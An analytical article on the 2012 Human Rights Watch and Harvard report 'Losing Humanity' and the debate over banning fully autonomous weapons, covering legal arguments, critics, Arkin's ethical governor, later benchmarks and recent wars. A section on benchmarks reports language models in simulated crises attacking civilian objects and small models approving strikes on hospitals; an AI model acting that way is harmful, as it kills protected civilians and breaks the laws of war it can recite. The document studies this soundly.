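# "Losing Humanity" (2012): The Human Rights Watch and Harvard Report on Killer Robots

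## What the report is and how it was received

*Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* (2012) is a 50-page report about weapons that did not yet exist. Human Rights Watch, which investigates human rights abuses and presses governments to end them, published it with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic on 19 November 2012. The two groups argued that a weapon able to choose and fire on targets without human intervention could not obey international humanitarian law, the treaties and customary rules that limit how states and armed groups fight. They also argued that such a weapon would lack compassion, make it easier for leaders to start wars, and leave nobody whom a court could fairly hold responsible for an unlawful killing. They called for a preemptive ban, before any army had fielded the weapon.

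Others had already called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies why some humanitarian causes gain attention and others don't, listed these earlier calls on the blog Duck of Minerva the day the report was published. A few academics had called for a ban since at least 2004. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, had proposed a norm against the weapons in Berlin in 2010, and Article 36, a small campaigning group, had called for a ban in April 2012. Human Rights Watch had more influence than these earlier advocates. Carpenter's research had found that the most important factor in whether a weapons campaign became prominent was whether Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross were involved, and Carpenter expected the issue to move quickly from the fringe to the centre of disarmament work.

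### Authors and method

Bonnie Docherty, who worked at both Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, researched and wrote the report, and two students at the clinic contributed. Steve Goose, the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, edited it. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, gave it a technical review. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997 for the campaign against landmines, encouraged the work.

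Sharkey, who checked the report's engineering, was not a neutral reviewer, because he had been calling for legislation against such weapons since 2007. Docherty also relied on a telephone interview with him for the working definition of a robot. Neither fact makes the technical passages wrong.

Human Rights Watch is best known for sending researchers to places where abuses have happened, but for this report there were no such places to visit. Docherty worked from published sources, military planning papers and interviews with experts. The report relies heavily on the planning papers because they are its evidence that armed forces wanted full autonomy. Robohub's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a response from the robotics community a day after publication, picked out the most striking lines. The US Department of Defense's roadmap for unmanned systems from 2011 to 2036 projected "gradually reducing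 the degree of human control". The US Army described supervised autonomy as a current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one.

Roadmaps of this kind set out aspirations more than orders, and according to these ones, the legal and ethical questions were still unsettled. Human Rights Watch itself acknowledged that no major power had decided to deploy a fully autonomous weapon. The roadmaps therefore show fairly well what military planners hoped to develop, but they are weak evidence that anyone had a programme to develop it.

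### What the terms mean

Docherty sorted robotic weapons by how much a human takes part in each attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select a target and fire only when a person commands it. With a human on the loop, the weapon can do both by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, no person has any input into the attack.

Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapon" to cover both weapons that operate without human supervision and those that nominally have a human on the loop, but with supervision "so limited" that they work as if nobody were there. Docherty cited the US Army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, a supporter of the technology, who had written that oversight would be worthless if the operator were a mere rubber stamp. The wider definition makes sense, since a state could otherwise escape the ban by sitting a soldier in front of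 a screen. But it doesn't specify how much time or information the operator needs, so a treaty drafter can't use it to decide when supervision is too limited. Human Rights Watch has since adopted a different test. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines autonomous weapons systems as those that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor processing instead of human inputs. This test depends on how the weapon picks its target, not on how closely someone is watching.

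The legal case rests on five further terms:

- Distinction is the rule that attackers must tell combatants from civilians and may target only the combatants.
- Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. It permits some civilian deaths, and whoever plans the attack has to weigh two things that have no common unit.
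- Military necessity allows force only as far as defeating the enemy requires, and only within the other rules.
- The Martens Clause is a treaty provision, dating from 1899, for cases that no specific rule covers. It applies the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" to them. Docherty read it as a prohibition on weapons that offend that conscience.
- An Article 36 review is the legal check of a new weapon that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, requires of its member states.

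### The weapons of 2012 and the forecast

Since no fully autonomous weapon existed, Docherty argued from precursors. Three of them give a fair idea of the range.

The US Navy first mounted the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft, on a ship in 1980. Its radar finds the target, and the gun fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute without waiting for an order, which a crew would have only seconds to give. Sailors switch the system on and can stop it, so a human is on the loop. It normally targets munitions rather than people.

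Samsung built the SGR-1, a sentry robot that targets people, for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Each one costs about $200,000. Its sensors can detect a person roughly two miles away by day and one mile away at night, and it carries a machine gun and a 40 mm grenade launcher. A soldier at a command post decides whether to fire. *Shaking the Foundations*, Human Rights Watch's follow-up report on policing and human rights, described the same arrangement in 2014. But the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had reported that the sentry also had an automatic mode. If that is right, human control depended on the chosen setting rather than on a technical limit.

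The third example, Northrop Grumman's X-47B, was an unarmed prototype jet for the US Navy that flew a programmed mission with no pilot steering it, even remotely. Docherty counted it because it had two weapons bays that could hold 4,500 pounds of payload. The Navy designed it to operate from aircraft carriers, and it made its first carrier landing in July 2013, eight months after the report came out.

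None of these machines is a fully autonomous weapon. The Phalanx engages targets by itself but only has to recognise fast objects flying at a ship. The SGR-1 detects people in a strip of land where almost nobody is supposed to be, and leaves the judgement to a soldier. The X-47B carried no weapons. It was reasonable to expect engineers to combine these abilities one day. But none of the machines could tell a civilian from a fighter in a crowded place, which is the ability the legal argument depends on, so they are little evidence of when or whether that ability would arrive.

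Docherty relied on other people's predictions for the timing. In the report's summary, "some military and robotics experts" put full autonomy 20 to 30 years away (2032 to 2042). Human Rights Watch changed "some" to "many" in the press release and added that a few experts thought it would come sooner. *Killer robots must be stopped, say campaigners*, Stop Killer Robots' extract from a February 2013 Observer story, reports that Sharkey expected such weapons within the decade. Critics thought they would probably never exist. Such a wide range suggests guesswork more than measurement, but the case for acting early did not really depend on the date. Goose and Docherty both argued for urgency because governments would find the technology harder to give up the more they had invested in it.

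### What it asked for

Human Rights Watch and the clinic recommended that all states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international treaty, and adopt national laws and policies to the same effect. They also recommended that states begin reviewing any technology or component that could lead to such weapons, from the start of development through testing, even before anyone had turned it into a weapon. For roboticists, they recommended a professional code of conduct for research on autonomous weapons, so that designers would consider the legal and ethical problems at every stage.

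### Press coverage and the dispute over tone

Most outlets put "killer robots" in the headline, a phrase Human Rights Watch had used in the report's title. Some of the science fiction language also came from the campaigners. In the press release, Goose called for action before the weapons crossed the line "from science fiction to feasibility", and Harvard Law School's announcement included a similar line from Docherty.

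AFP's article, *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012), opened with "Hollywood-style robots" that could shoot people without permission, and called the South Korean sentry perhaps the closest thing to the Terminator. Williams also told reporters of having had "visions of the Terminator". The article explained that a human had to authorise the sentry's fire, but it described the X-47B as already able to land on carriers and refuel in the air, when it had done neither.

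Other coverage confused the report's subject with drones, which were then part of a separate argument about American targeted killings. The Guardian's *'Killer robots' should be banned, say human rights groups* led with "autonomous drones". IPS's *Rights Groups Call for Ban on Futuristic Killer Robots* (2012) began with Predator strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, and Goose had to explain that a human selects a drone's target and decides when to fire. Carpenter had praised the report for separating the two subjects.

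A more serious error was to report that fully autonomous weapons were under development. Human Rights Watch had named the United States, China, Germany, Israel and others as countries involved in the push towards greater autonomy. Fox News' *Rights group calls for ban on armed killer robots* reported instead that fully autonomous drones and sentry robots were under development in those countries. Even JURIST's *Rights group advocates ban on fully autonomous weapons* (2012), a legal news item with a sober headline, reported that the weapons were in development. Popular Science's *Human Rights Watch Wants An International Ban On Autonomous Killer Robots* also started from a film plot, but it made a point that most of the coverage missed, that "fully autonomous" is hard to define and therefore hard to ban.

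In a Guardian column of 3 December, Noel Sharkey told readers to forget cyborgs bent on destroying humanity. He saw the danger in mindless machines programmed to pick out targets and kill them. Robots and Avatars' *'America's mindless killer robots must be stopped' by Noel Sharkey* (2012) reproduces the opening of the column.

The best-known complaint about tone came three months later and concerned a petition rather than the report. In *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots*, Wittes (2013) objected to an email asking supporters to sign an appeal to President Obama. Benjamin Wittes edits Lawfare, a website on national security law, where he and two law professors had been debating autonomous weapons with Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch. He had found that exchange thoughtful but thought the email "quite extreme". It described a robot that might not recognise a child's toy gun or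 understand a mother pleading for the child's life, and it referred to stopping "this program before it is finished", as though a single programme existed.

Malinowski conceded that the wording was "clearly over-simplified" but defended the practice, arguing that large organisations simplify when they petition because policymakers need to know that the public would be horrified, and that careful discussion can follow. This is a fair account of how campaigns work, but simplifying has a drawback when the dispute is about which weapons to prohibit. Malinowski also summed up Human Rights Watch's position as wanting a human always in the loop for lethal decisions, which by the report's own definitions is a stricter demand than the one Docherty had made.

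A reader who wanted a ban raised a different objection in a reply to Carpenter on Duck of Minerva. The reader thought the focus on civilian casualties was a weak foundation, likely to lead to codes of ethics and cautious deployment rather than a treaty, and preferred to argue that people have a right not to be killed by a machine's decision. Carpenter answered that campaigners choose the argument most likely to persuade their audience, and that lawyers and militaries listen to arguments about protecting civilians.

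### Did it call for a ban on every supervised weapon?

On 21 November 2012, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the sharpest early attack on the report, *Rage Against the Machines*. The paper accused Human Rights Watch of "needless fear-mongering" and interpreted the proposed treaty as banning both weapons that fire without human oversight and all weapons that fire on their own while a human supervises and can override them. That interpretation would extend the ban to the Phalanx, which had been protecting ships for three decades.

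CNAS misread the report by quoting its descriptions of two categories of weapon as if they were the terms of the proposed ban. The recommendation covers only fully autonomous weapons. Docherty's definition includes on-the-loop weapons only when human supervision is too limited to matter, so a weapon with a real override would not be banned. The mistake is understandable, though, because the definition does not say how limited the supervision must be. An operator with a few seconds to veto a Phalanx engagement has limited supervision by any ordinary standard, yet Docherty treated such systems as precursors to fully autonomous weapons.

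CNAS also called the out-of-the-loop category "logically ludicrous" because every weapon belongs to a command structure and carries out missions that humans design. That objection concerns command of the mission, whereas Docherty's categories concern who selects the particular target and decides to fire. A commander can order a machine into an area and remain fully in command of the mission, yet have no part in choosing whom it shoots.

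The CNAS post is stronger when it proposes an alternative, limits that depend on where and how a commander uses the weapon. A weapon that is discriminate against a tank battalion in open country may not be discriminate against snipers in a city. CNAS doubted that any capable power would give up a large military advantage for a blanket treaty, and cited Britain's failed attempt to outlaw submarines after the First World War. Goose cited the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies had widely fielded them, and told IPS that a treaty on killer robots was achievable "in the near term".

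On the day that CNAS published its post, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. Reason's *Pentagon Says Armed Drones Will Always Be Under Human Control* assured readers that there would be "no SkyNet". The directive itself required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard Wittes quoted on Lawfare in *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2012). Governments could now choose between the treaty ban that Human Rights Watch wanted and internal controls like the Pentagon's. Human Rights Watch and its allies launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013 to push for the ban. Kenneth Anderson and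 Matthew Waxman, the two law professors in the Lawfare debate, proposed a third option, in which norms for these weapons would develop step by step from the existing laws of war.

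## Whether machines can obey the laws of war

Anderson and Waxman's plan to build on the existing laws of war assumes that an autonomous weapon could follow them. Docherty thought it could not, and gave an example for each of the main rules on attacks.

### The case that they cannot

"Losing Humanity" illustrates the problem of distinction with a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would understand the mother's fear and the children's game, and would not shoot. A robot might register only a person running towards it and two others with guns. Docherty had in mind recent wars, in which the countries likely to field such weapons first had mostly fought insurgents. Insurgents seldom wear uniforms, so soldiers had to identify fighters by their behaviour.

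Docherty made two claims about scenes like this. The first is that a robot's sensors might not be good enough, which better engineering could fix. The second is that judging what people intend requires emotions. Docherty took this from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who argued that a system without emotions can't use its own emotional states to predict what others will feel or do. If they are right, better sensors won't solve the problem. But there may be other ways of reading people, just as someone who has never had a panic attack can still learn to recognise one.

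Proportionality becomes an issue if, for example, a robot has found an enemy leader in a city and a school bus appears. The leader is a lawful target, but whether the strike is lawful now depends on how much the leader's death would help the attacker and how many children would probably die. Docherty argued that programmers could not foresee every such situation, so the robot would have to interpret it on the spot. The legal standards for this judgment are not easy to write as code. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done, and the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty appeals to "common sense and good faith".

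"Losing Humanity" illustrates the principle of military necessity with a robot sentry that has shot an intruder, who is now on the ground. The intruder may be faking, may be lightly wounded and easy to capture, or may be too badly hurt to fight, in which case a second shot would be unlawful. A robot that can't tell which is true might fire again.

Better sensors would help in all three cases, but someone would still have to judge what a person intends, or how many civilian lives a military gain is worth.

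### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had the most developed proposal for building compliance into a weapon. The "ethical governor" is software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It runs three checks:

1. It compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation stops the attack.
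2. It checks whether the robot's orders require the attack. If they don't, the robot holds fire, even though nothing forbids the shot.
3. It estimates the likely civilian harm and the chance of military success, and weighs them against the importance of the target. It also looks for the weapon and aim that would do the least harm to civilians.

Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulation based on a 2006 incident in which American forces held fire on Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor also blocked the attack. But a cemetery is an easy case because it appears on a map. The governor relies on data from the rest of the robot, so if the sensors label a child as a fighter, the robot can kill the child even when all three checks work correctly.

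Docherty rejected the governor mainly because of the third check, arguing that proportionality takes more than balancing numbers and that a robot could not reproduce the human judgement involved. Docherty also pointed out that even supporters of the technology acknowledged "daunting problems" in telling soldiers from civilians. But Docherty was judging the robot against the law itself, whereas Arkin had promised only that it would behave better than human soldiers, who also break the law.

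The other possible solution was "strong AI", meaning machines whose intelligence matches or exceeds a human's. Docherty dismissed it as too far off to plan for, quoting Sharkey's view that human-like AI would remain science fiction for perhaps 100 years.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

The fullest legal reply came from Michael Schmitt, then chair of the international law department at the US Naval War College. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, accused Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Biological weapons, for example, are illegal even against enemy soldiers, while a rifle is legal even though shooting a civilian with it is a crime. A weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if, given its intended use, an attacker could never direct it at a lawful target. Iraq's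 inaccurate Scud missiles did not meet that definition in 1991 because Iraq could have fired them at troops in open desert, but launching them at cities was unlawful.

Even a robot that cannot tell civilians from soldiers could therefore be lawful in a place without civilians. Schmitt gave the examples of a tank formation in remote desert and warships far from shipping lanes. The robot's users would have to confine it there, for instance by limiting its range or operating time. A robot designed to hunt people in cities, however, would be unlawful in itself unless it could distinguish fighters from civilians, and no new treaty would be needed to ban it.

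This refutes the claim that every fully autonomous weapon would break the law. It does much less to weaken Docherty's examples of the mother and the school bus, because both are set in the kind of place where Schmitt's own test is hardest to pass.

Schmitt tried to show how a machine might handle doubt about a target. Under the law, attackers must hold fire when they have enough doubt to make a reasonable person hesitate. Software could use sensor data to estimate the probability that a target is lawful. Signs that the target is a child would lower the estimate, and a weapon would raise it. Human operators could set the level below which the robot must not fire. Schmitt admitted that this would be "highly challenging". One difficulty is that a child with a toy gun would show signs that push the estimate in both directions.

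To help assess proportionality, armed forces already use a procedure called the collateral damage estimate methodology. Planners estimate civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. The result determines how senior the approving officer must be, but not whether the strike is lawful. Schmitt thought a machine could usually make these estimates about as reliably as the existing procedure.

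Military advantage is harder to compute. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying the same tank far from the front, and Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to make such judgements robustly in the near future. The proposed solution was for humans to set a cautious ceiling on civilian casualties for each type of target before launch. The weapon could then raise the ceiling if it found a group of tanks instead of one, or adjust it depending on whether a tank was heading towards or away from the front.

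A ceiling like that would probably stop the robot from firing in the school bus case, because the expected deaths would exceed it. But a human would then have made the value judgement in advance, and the machine would mostly be counting. This is a sensible design, though it partly concedes Docherty's point.

Schmitt made a stronger point about human fallibility. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing. Schmitt also cited a rule that Docherty had not examined, which requires attackers to choose the available means likely to harm civilians least, provided they lose no military advantage. Under that rule, an autonomous weapon would be illegal wherever a human-controlled one could do the same job more safely for civilians and without much risk to its operator.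 A ban would also rule out autonomous weapons where they were the safer choice.

### Wittes and Malinowski on human error

Wittes (2012), in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans*, had made a similar argument about safer robots more bluntly. Wittes wrote that a total ban would mean "preserving a minimum level of human error in targeting". It would make sense only if humans did better than machines in every possible use, and if there were even one exception, the ban would lead to civilian deaths. As possible exceptions, Wittes suggested an underwater weapon that hunts military submarines, since very few civilian submarines look like them, and a missile defence system that protects people better without an operator slowing it down. Wittes didn't claim to know that such machines would work, but argued that Human Rights Watch couldn't rule it out.

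Tom Malinowski answered for Human Rights Watch in a post that Wittes (2012) published as *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems*. He agreed that robots have real advantages because they don't panic, tire or get angry, and can approach a target closely without fear of dying. But he argued that a remotely controlled robot has the same advantages and leaves a person to decide whether to kill. He said the submarine hunter would work just as well if a human had to approve the torpedo launch. That example is awkward for his argument because radio barely penetrates seawater, so the weapon would often be out of contact. The argument is much stronger on land and in the air, at least while the data link works.

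Malinowski also said that Human Rights Watch had not argued for banning systems that fire on unmanned objects such as incoming missiles. Wittes welcomed this but doubted that it matched the report. The proposed ban covered weapons with too little supervision, and Docherty had quoted an expert who said that a person had half a second to veto one existing system, a land-based gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. In its April 2013 review of the Pentagon's policy, Human Rights Watch classed that gun, along with the Phalanx and Iron Dome, as "automatic" rather than autonomous, because they follow a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. This exempts the systems that nobody wanted to ban, but it makes the boundary a matter of degree, since all software follows a program and environments can be more or less structured.

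Malinowski had asked what civilians could gain from removing the human controller. Wittes imagined a small, quiet drone watching a terrorist leader who stays close to women and children to deter an attack. The drone carries a tiny explosive charge and strikes when everyone else is far enough away, choosing the moment faster than any human operator could. It is a good example, but a ban on weapons that select their own targets might not cover this drone, because humans have already chosen its target.

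By January 2013 Malinowski had conceded a good deal. In the post that Wittes (2013) introduced as *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots*, he accepted that a robot strike of this sort might satisfy proportionality, and that in some cases autonomous robots could lawfully use force even against people. He still objected that nobody could write rules in advance for a battlefield that keeps changing. A robot programmed to expect uniforms might meet children wearing jackets taken from dead soldiers. Enemy troops might abandon their tanks for pickup trucks just as civilians were fleeing in pickups too. He argued that a ban would be simpler than regulation. His argument is more modest than Docherty's and easier to defend.

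Wittes argued that a ban was unnecessary because states must already obey the laws of war and review new weapons before using them. But a legal review examines a weapon's intended use in the abstract, and Schmitt explained that it does not normally consider proportionality, which depends on the circumstances of each attack. A weapon could therefore pass its review and still make the wrong decision about the school bus. The commander who sent it there would be responsible for preventing that.

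### How well AI reads people

Sharkey's 100-year forecast was wrong about reasoning. Fourteen years later, general-purpose AI models can discuss law, medicine or a stranger's motives in ordinary language, and they do better than most people on many tests. There is much less evidence about whether a weapon carrying such a model would be reliable in combat.

Later research has also weakened the claim that reading people requires emotions. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six AI models five standard tests of emotional intelligence in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for the people in the original studies. An earlier comparison with 1,907 people, described in *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, found that GPT-4 matched or exceeded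 people on tests of false beliefs, irony and hints, and did worse only at spotting a faux pas. These systems answer questions about feelings well although nobody built them to have a soldier's emotions.

However, written tests leave out much of the difficulty. A written version of Docherty's example would probably mention that the mother is frightened and the guns are toys, while a robot would have to work that out from moving images, perhaps through smoke. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) reports that models do worse when they have to infer mental states from video alone. *DialToM* (2026) cites two studies in which leading models kept track of what people believed or wanted but failed to use this to predict or choose behaviour. Some written tests are also hard for models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one on which GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance, though GPT-4o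 is now an old model and results like these go out of date quickly.

### How well AI applies the law

Models do well on tests of the rules of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law and ethics, and the best scored 95.4%. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians and asks for the main constraint. The correct answer restates the proportionality rule. The question doesn't test whether a model can judge if 15 deaths would be too many, as a commander must.

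GPT-4o, one of the two top scorers, was also one of three models that Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, placed in 90 simulated international crises, where they chose military actions over many turns. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%, and their tolerance for civilian casualties rose as the crises went on. Drinkall used ordinary commercial models and did not claim to predict how specially adapted military systems would behave. Even so, a model that can state the rule on distinction may break it when trying to win.

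*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. It contains 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with dilemmas such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings, and measures how often each model's recommendations comply with the law.

| Model | Lawful recommendations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Three small models that can run on field hardware | 31.0–38.5% |
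| The same small models, compressed to 4 bits | 7.5–14.5% |

The small models matter because an enemy can jam a weapon's link to a distant operator or data centre, which is one of the main military reasons for autonomy. A weapon that has lost its link has to rely on the computer it carries. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. They also took about 30 seconds per decision, while Li and colleagues had set a tactical limit of five seconds. These results are from early 2026, and small models keep improving.

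The test has two weaknesses. The three judges that marked the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, were AI models that were also being tested, and one of them got the top score. The published results also include no human scores for comparison. Arkin and Wittes both argued that machines might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and a 92% score can't settle that until someone gives officers the same scenarios.

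### Ukraine and Gaza

Battlefield evidence is thinner and harder to check. In Ukraine, the best-documented use of AI in attacks is terminal guidance. An operator picks a target on a video feed, and software steers the drone through the last stretch, where jamming would otherwise cut the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the success rate of such strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person chooses the targets in these strikes, so the figures don't show whether software can choose targets lawfully.

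There are also claims of fuller autonomy. The makers of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told New Scientist in 2023 that it had carried out a few attacks without human involvement, and in 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. Neither account included figures on mistaken targets. Most civilians are also gone from much of the front line, so it is closer to Schmitt's desert than to Docherty's street.

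Gaza is closer to the setting Docherty had in mind, but the documented systems there only recommend targets, and people carry out the attacks. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew that about one in ten had been misidentified, and that officers often spent around 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

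If the officers' account is right, having a human in the loop did little to protect civilians. The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Humans set that casualty ceiling in advance, and it is much like the one Schmitt proposed. Such a ceiling protects civilians only as much as the people who set it want it to.

### Public conscience

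The Martens Clause argument applies even to a weapon that makes no mistakes, because such a weapon might still offend the public conscience. Docherty's evidence was an opinion survey that Arkin, a supporter of the technology, had helped conduct. More than half of the respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a life, in open war or in covert operations, and acceptance fell as human control decreased. The sample was small, and Docherty treated the survey more as an illustration than as a measurement.

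Larger polls have since had similar results. When Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2020, 62% opposed using lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. But opinion depends on how pollsters describe the choice. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to use such weapons if the weapons would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries were doing so.

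Schmitt thought the Martens Clause hardly mattered, because treaties now cover so much that a weapon that satisfied them all was very unlikely to violate the clause. Docherty had claimed only that fully autonomous weapons "might contravene" it. The polls suggest that a treaty ban would be popular, but they are weaker evidence that existing law already bans these weapons.

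## Whether removing humans removes compassion and accountability

Docherty thought that fully autonomous weapons would be dangerous even if they obeyed every rule on attacks, because soldiers sometimes hold fire when the law would let them shoot. For example, a child with a rifle may be a lawful target in battle, but a soldier who sees a child may look for another way to deal with the threat. Human Rights Watch called human qualities like this compassion "non-legal" checks on killing, and a robot would have none of them.

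### Compassion, fear and anger

Docherty quoted the political scientist Armin Krishnan to show how strong this restraint is. Krishnan wrote that "most people would rather die than kill somebody". The best-known evidence for a similar reluctance came from S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who reported in 1947 that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a typical battle. Historians no longer trust the figure. Roger Spiller, who went through Marshall's records in the 1980s, found no sign of the statistics behind it.

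In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, cites a figure of about 90% for soldiers who shot at the enemy in the Vietnam War. He treats this as the share who will kill when the law allows it. That goes too far, since a soldier may fire to keep the enemy's heads down, or aim to miss. But so many soldiers would not have shot if they would rather die than kill. Many people are reluctant to kill, and armies train recruits to overcome that reluctance, so Krishnan's claim is at best an exaggeration of something true.

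Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argued that a machine without emotions would protect civilians better. A frightened soldier may shoot at a doubtful target because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, since losing it costs only money, and it won't take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin also suggested that robots working alongside soldiers could report any crimes they recorded.

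Arkin's main evidence about soldiers was a survey by US Army medical experts in Iraq in the late summer of 2006. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reported that 10% of the soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property needlessly, which included theft, hitting and kicking. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half would report a member of their own team for unethical behaviour. The finding most useful to Arkin was that soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. The news story *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007) reported this finding and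 gave the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines.

The survey supports Arkin's premise that anger makes soldiers behave worse. But the 10% figure doesn't cover unlawful killing, and the survey didn't compare soldiers with robots. The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, also drew a different lesson from the answers, that good leadership keeps troops from acting on bad thoughts.

Heller tried to weigh the good that compassion does against the harm that other emotions cause. Compassion can't prevent a killing when the soldier doesn't know it's a mistake. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% of those in Afghanistan. Compassion also doesn't help much when a crew is dropping bombs from 25,000 feet. Heller weighs the lives that mercy saves against those taken deliberately in 20 places in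 the world where, by one count, armed groups and governments were each year killing more than 1,000 civilians on purpose.

However, the victims of massacres can be counted, while nobody records the people soldiers decide to spare. Many massacres also result from policy rather than rage, and a government that orders one could use robots to carry it out.

Heller also questions whether mercy towards enemy fighters is always good. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German soldier enjoying the spring weather and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. An armed child who escapes could be just as dangerous. Most people would still want a soldier facing that child to look for an alternative to shooting, but the risk falls on the soldier's comrades.

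### Repression and easier wars

Docherty's second argument was that rulers who order attacks on their own people would not have to worry about robots disobeying. Even hardened troops may refuse such an order or change sides. In December 1989 the Romanian army went over to the protesters, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell within days. In Beijing six months earlier, one general had refused to lead troops against the demonstrators, but other units obeyed and killed hundreds of people or more. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, about two-thirds of volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because a scientist told them to, which also suggests that refusal is far from certain. Still, rulers can't know in advance what their troops will do, and that uncertainty restrains them.

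Heller answers that programmers could make the machine refuse to attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, whatever its orders. Arkin had proposed requiring two people's permission to change such rules. This might stop a rogue officer, but not a government that controls both people. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report on accountability, similarly argues that repressive regimes could alter or override any programming meant to restrain a robot. This is Docherty's strongest argument from emotion, because it holds even if robots identify people perfectly.

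Third, "Losing Humanity" argued that leaders may go to war more readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers, which would shift the burden of war from soldiers to civilians. Some evidence suggests that leaders use force more easily when the risk to their own troops is low. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it didn't need authorisation to keep bombing Libya, partly because American forces there faced little danger.

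Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*, objected that this reasoning amounts to holding the lives of soldiers and civilians "hostage" to control politicians. They argued that it would deny an army its most humane way of fighting so that leaders won't fight too often, using the people who die as a means to that end. They added that leaders can also be too reluctant to use force, and that the argument would also count against existing weapons that strike from a distance.

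The hostage objection is strong if autonomous weapons are the most humane way to fight, but that is disputed. If they aren't, a ban would not deprive civilians of any protection. It would not necessarily put many soldiers at risk either, since an army could still use remotely controlled robots.

That last fact also weakens Docherty's argument, because a ban would leave leaders with drones and cruise missiles, which already let them attack at little risk. Heller nevertheless says the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they would make war easier, and thinks critics understate it. If the weapons also killed fewer civilians, leaders would have one less reason to hold back. But Heller points out that most weapons of the past century have also made war easier. Autonomy could go further by letting a force fight more wars at once, since it wouldn't need an operator for every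 aircraft.

### Whether the critics idealise soldiers

Heller argues more broadly that critics compare the robot with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger. In 2025 the Harvard National Security Journal published a symposium on the article, with two replies and Heller's response.

Schwarz and Renic, a political theorist and an ethicist who both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replied that they knew of no critic whose argument depended on humans in war being even mostly good. They argue that killing has a moral meaning that only humans, even flawed ones, can understand. They accused Heller of idealising the machine instead. Heller cited a threat detector that recognised weapons with "nearly 95% certainty", a figure that came from a company's promotional video. The product was designed to find concealed weapons in places like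 shopping malls and hotels.

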